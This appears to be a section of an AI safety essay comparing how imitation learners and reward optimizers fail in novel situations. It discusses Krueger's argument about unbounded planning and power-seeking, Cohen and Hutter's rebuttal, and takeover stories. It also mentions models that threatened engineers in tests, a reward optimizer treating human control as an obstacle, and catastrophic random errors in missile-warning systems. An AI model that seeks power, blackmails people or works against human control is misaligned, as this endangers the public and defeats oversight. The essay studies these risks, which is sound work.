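An imitator that drops a carrot or repeats a compass direction does little harm. To cause a catastrophe on its own, it would have to plan well toward a goal that people would reject. David Krueger argued in a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, that imitation could produce such a system.

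His argument starts from the fact that people plan. A flexible network that prefers simple rules, trained to copy people's decisions, should learn something like the planning behind them. But it probably won't learn exactly the right process. In Krueger's example, the person looks only a limited distance ahead and the imitator learns a version without the limit:

$$\text{person: } \max \sum_{t=0}^{H} r_t \qquad\qquad \text{imitator: } \max \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r_t$$

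Here $r_t$ is how much the person values what happens at time *t*, and *H* is how far ahead she looks. The second rule is simpler because it doesn't specify *H*. For a shopkeeper deciding how much milk to order, the two rules give the same answer. But a planner that looks ahead forever has far more reason to gather money and power, since it will always have a use for them.

Krueger was quite unsure how much this mattered. He noted that an approximate copy of a person might be good enough, and that developers might be able to rule out planning by restricting what the network can represent.

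Cohen and Hutter answer a version of the argument in which "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would". A reinforcement learner chooses actions by their reward, so it might know what people want and still do something else. An imitator's only criterion is what a human would do. Cohen and Hutter ask why an imitator clever enough to take over the world couldn't tell human plans from optimal ones.

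They also consider a more modest failure, in which the imitator copies people in most settings but optimizes in a few where the recorded actions were optimal. They reply that a learner has to explain all of its data together, and "act like a human, except in settings A, B and C" is a clumsy explanation. They add that developers couldn't accidentally train it only on optimal actions, because people can't recognize which actions are optimal. They expect an advanced learner that starts with a slightly wrong rule to correct it if a better one is close by.

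This reply is strong wherever the records are enough to distinguish the rules. A system that tried to seize control whenever that would help its goal would behave nothing like the people in its data. But a planner of ordinary human ability, without the human limit on looking ahead, might behave very much like them, because most people never get a chance to seize control. The planner and the people would behave differently when the planner had options that no person has had, such as running thousands of copies of itself. The data can't show which rule is better in those situations, so training does not correct a learner that has the wrong one.

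The rebuttal therefore assumes that human behavior in familiar situations is enough to identify how people would plan in unfamiliar ones. Familiar behavior may contain a lot of evidence about this, because people reveal how far ahead they look when they save for retirement, spend an inheritance or neglect their teeth. An imitator that planned indefinitely far ahead would predict many of these choices badly, so a learner that had read millions of them would have good evidence that people plan only so far ahead. It is less clear whether the learner would apply the same limit when acting as an AI.

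Krueger has also suggested that networks learn in stages, and that a network might learn to plan before it learns the human restrictions on planning. In between, it could be a dangerous planner. But in behavior cloning, developers don't act on the network's outputs during training, so this stage would matter mainly if they deployed the system too early.

### Stories about taking over

An imitator might also fail by continuing the wrong story. In a 2022 story, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to see its own recent actions as the origin of a superintelligent AI and then acts as that AI would. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe a takeover but doesn't know how to carry one out. Connecting a novelist's keyboard to the internet would not make the villain's schemes work.

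That limits the harm an imitator could do in this way, but only to roughly what a person could do. Any novelist understands blackmail, and the tests in which models threatened engineers show that a plot doesn't have to be brilliant to be harmful. The limit also rises with the number of copies and what they can access. Thousands of copies of an imitator with access to companies' email could do much more damage than one person following the same story.

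### When a random mistake is enough

A failure can be catastrophic without being part of any plan if the system controls something dangerous. A car traveling at 30 meters per second (about 67 miles per hour) drifts sideways by about a meter each second if it points two degrees off course. With 90 centimeters to spare on each side, it leaves its lane in less than a second. The car's weight and speed cause the damage, whether or not the steering error was part of a pattern.

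Decisions about weapons are similar. Suppose an AI system assesses warnings of missile attacks and randomly mistakes one in 10,000 false alarms for a real attack. Over 1,000 false alarms, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 9.5 percent. If a government launches its missiles in response to even one, the damage will be just as great as if the error had been systematic.

A vote can remove most of these mistakes, as it can with random slips in a chain of thought. If a majority of three independent assessments decided each alarm, the chance of a mistake over the same 1,000 alarms would fall to about 0.003 percent. Hägele and colleagues saw this effect in o4-mini, an OpenAI model. When they averaged several of its answers to a science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. But they caution that this is often impractical for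 actions in the world, because the system can't return to the starting point and try again. It can still take a vote before an irreversible action, such as launching a missile.

The two kinds of error can combine. In the simulated nuclear crises, random accidents led to all-out war because GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions. A model that had chosen less extreme actions could have avoided all-out war despite the same accidents.

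### The two learners compared

The evidence is much better for some kinds of novelty than for others. For new combinations, researchers have tested both kinds of learner on the same tasks. For situations only an AI can be in, they have mostly tested models that had both kinds of training, so the entries below are partly inference. For unprecedented events, there is often no agreed right answer, so failures are hard to count.

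| Kind of novelty | Which fails more often? | How an imitator tends to fail | How a reward optimizer tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination of familiar things | The imitator, in most tests with a correct reward, though better demonstrations narrow the gap | Repeats a familiar action or can't recover from a slip. Usually minor, unless it controls something dangerous | Skillfully pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training, like the CoinRun agent |
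| Unprecedented event | Unknown | Acts as some person might, wisely or not. The harm depends on how much power it holds | Follows a reward that nobody checked for such an event, possibly to an extreme that no person would choose |
| Situation only an AI can be in | Unknown | Falls back on human or fictional characters, some of whom lie or threaten people | Carries on with its task when it should stop, and may treat human control as an obstacle |
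| Task beyond any human's ability | The imitator, where a program can check the result. Otherwise unknown | Stays near human level, so it mostly wastes its abilities | Finds plans that score well because of errors in the reward, which people may be unable to detect. Potentially the most harmful failure of all |
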